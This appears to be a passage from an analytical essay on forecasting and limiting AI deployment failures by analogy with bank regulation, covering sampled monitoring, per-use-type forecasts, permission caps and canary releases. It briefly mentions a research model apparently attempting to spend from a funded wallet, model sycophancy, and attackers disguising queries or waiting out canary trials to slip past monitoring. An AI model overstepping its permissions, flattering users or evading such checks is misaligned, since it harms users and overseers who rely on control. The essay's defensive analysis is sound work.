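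The warning comes only if attackers have near misses before they succeed. Suppose a model handles a billion queries a day, and the developer scores a random 100,000 of them. Then a new kind of query appears, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of the traffic and makes the model fail half the time. The first day's sample has a 63% chance of including one of these queries, but the model will have failed about 5,000 times by the end of that day. Faster updating therefore suits harms that a developer can tolerate for a few days. It would have been a reasonable defence against sycophancy if OpenAI had been measuring it.

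### Separate forecasts for each kind of use

A regime-switching model would treat traffic as a changing mixture of kinds of use, each with its own failure rate. The forecasting papers don't propose this. The nearest published idea is Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis of test sets that lack a rare kind of query, and their remedy is to retrain the model rather than track the mixture.

The method might work better for AI than for markets. A bank has to infer the market's regime from noisy returns, but a developer can usually see whether a query asks for code, for personal advice or for an agent to do something. Here is an invented example:

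| Kind of use | Failures per 10 million queries | Share at release | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1 | 97% | 85% |
| Personal advice | 100 | 2% | 10% |
| Agents with tools | 1,000 | 1% | 5% |
| All queries | | 13 failures per 10 million | 61 failures per 10 million |

The overall failure rate rises almost fivefold, although no single kind of use has become more dangerous. A developer with one pooled forecast would still expect 13 failures per 10 million, while one that updated the share of each kind of use would forecast the new rate correctly. But estimating a separate failure rate for each kind of use requires data on each, and there is least data on the rarest kinds. As with markets, the method also can't account for a kind of use that nobody has seen yet, and hostile users may disguise their queries as one of the safer kinds.

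### Limits that need no forecast

The leverage ratio limits a bank's total exposure however safe its assets appear. The equivalent for AI is to limit what a model can do, whatever its estimated failure rate. Without access to a funded wallet, OpenAI's research model could not have spent from one, and nobody would have needed to estimate the probability that it would try. Developers could also cap an agent's spending or require a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse. Canary releases, an engineering practice not modelled on bank rules, already limit how many users a new version reaches.

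Canary releases protect less than they seem to against rare or deliberate failures. If a model fails once in a million queries and would handle a billion a day at full release, a trial on 1% of the traffic cuts daily failures from 1,000 to ten, which is still enough to detect the problem. If it fails once in ten billion, the same trial would take about 1,000 days on average to produce one failure. Attackers can also wait for the full release.

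Limits on permissions have no such gap, so they are best suited to catastrophic failures, where forecasts are least reliable and there is no equivalent of bank capital to absorb the losses. Their drawback is similar to the leverage ratio's, since they restrict safe uses as much as dangerous ones, and an agent that must ask before every action is not much use. They also apply only to systems that a developer controls. An attacker who finds a commercial model too restricted can switch to an open one, and according to the NCSC some already have.
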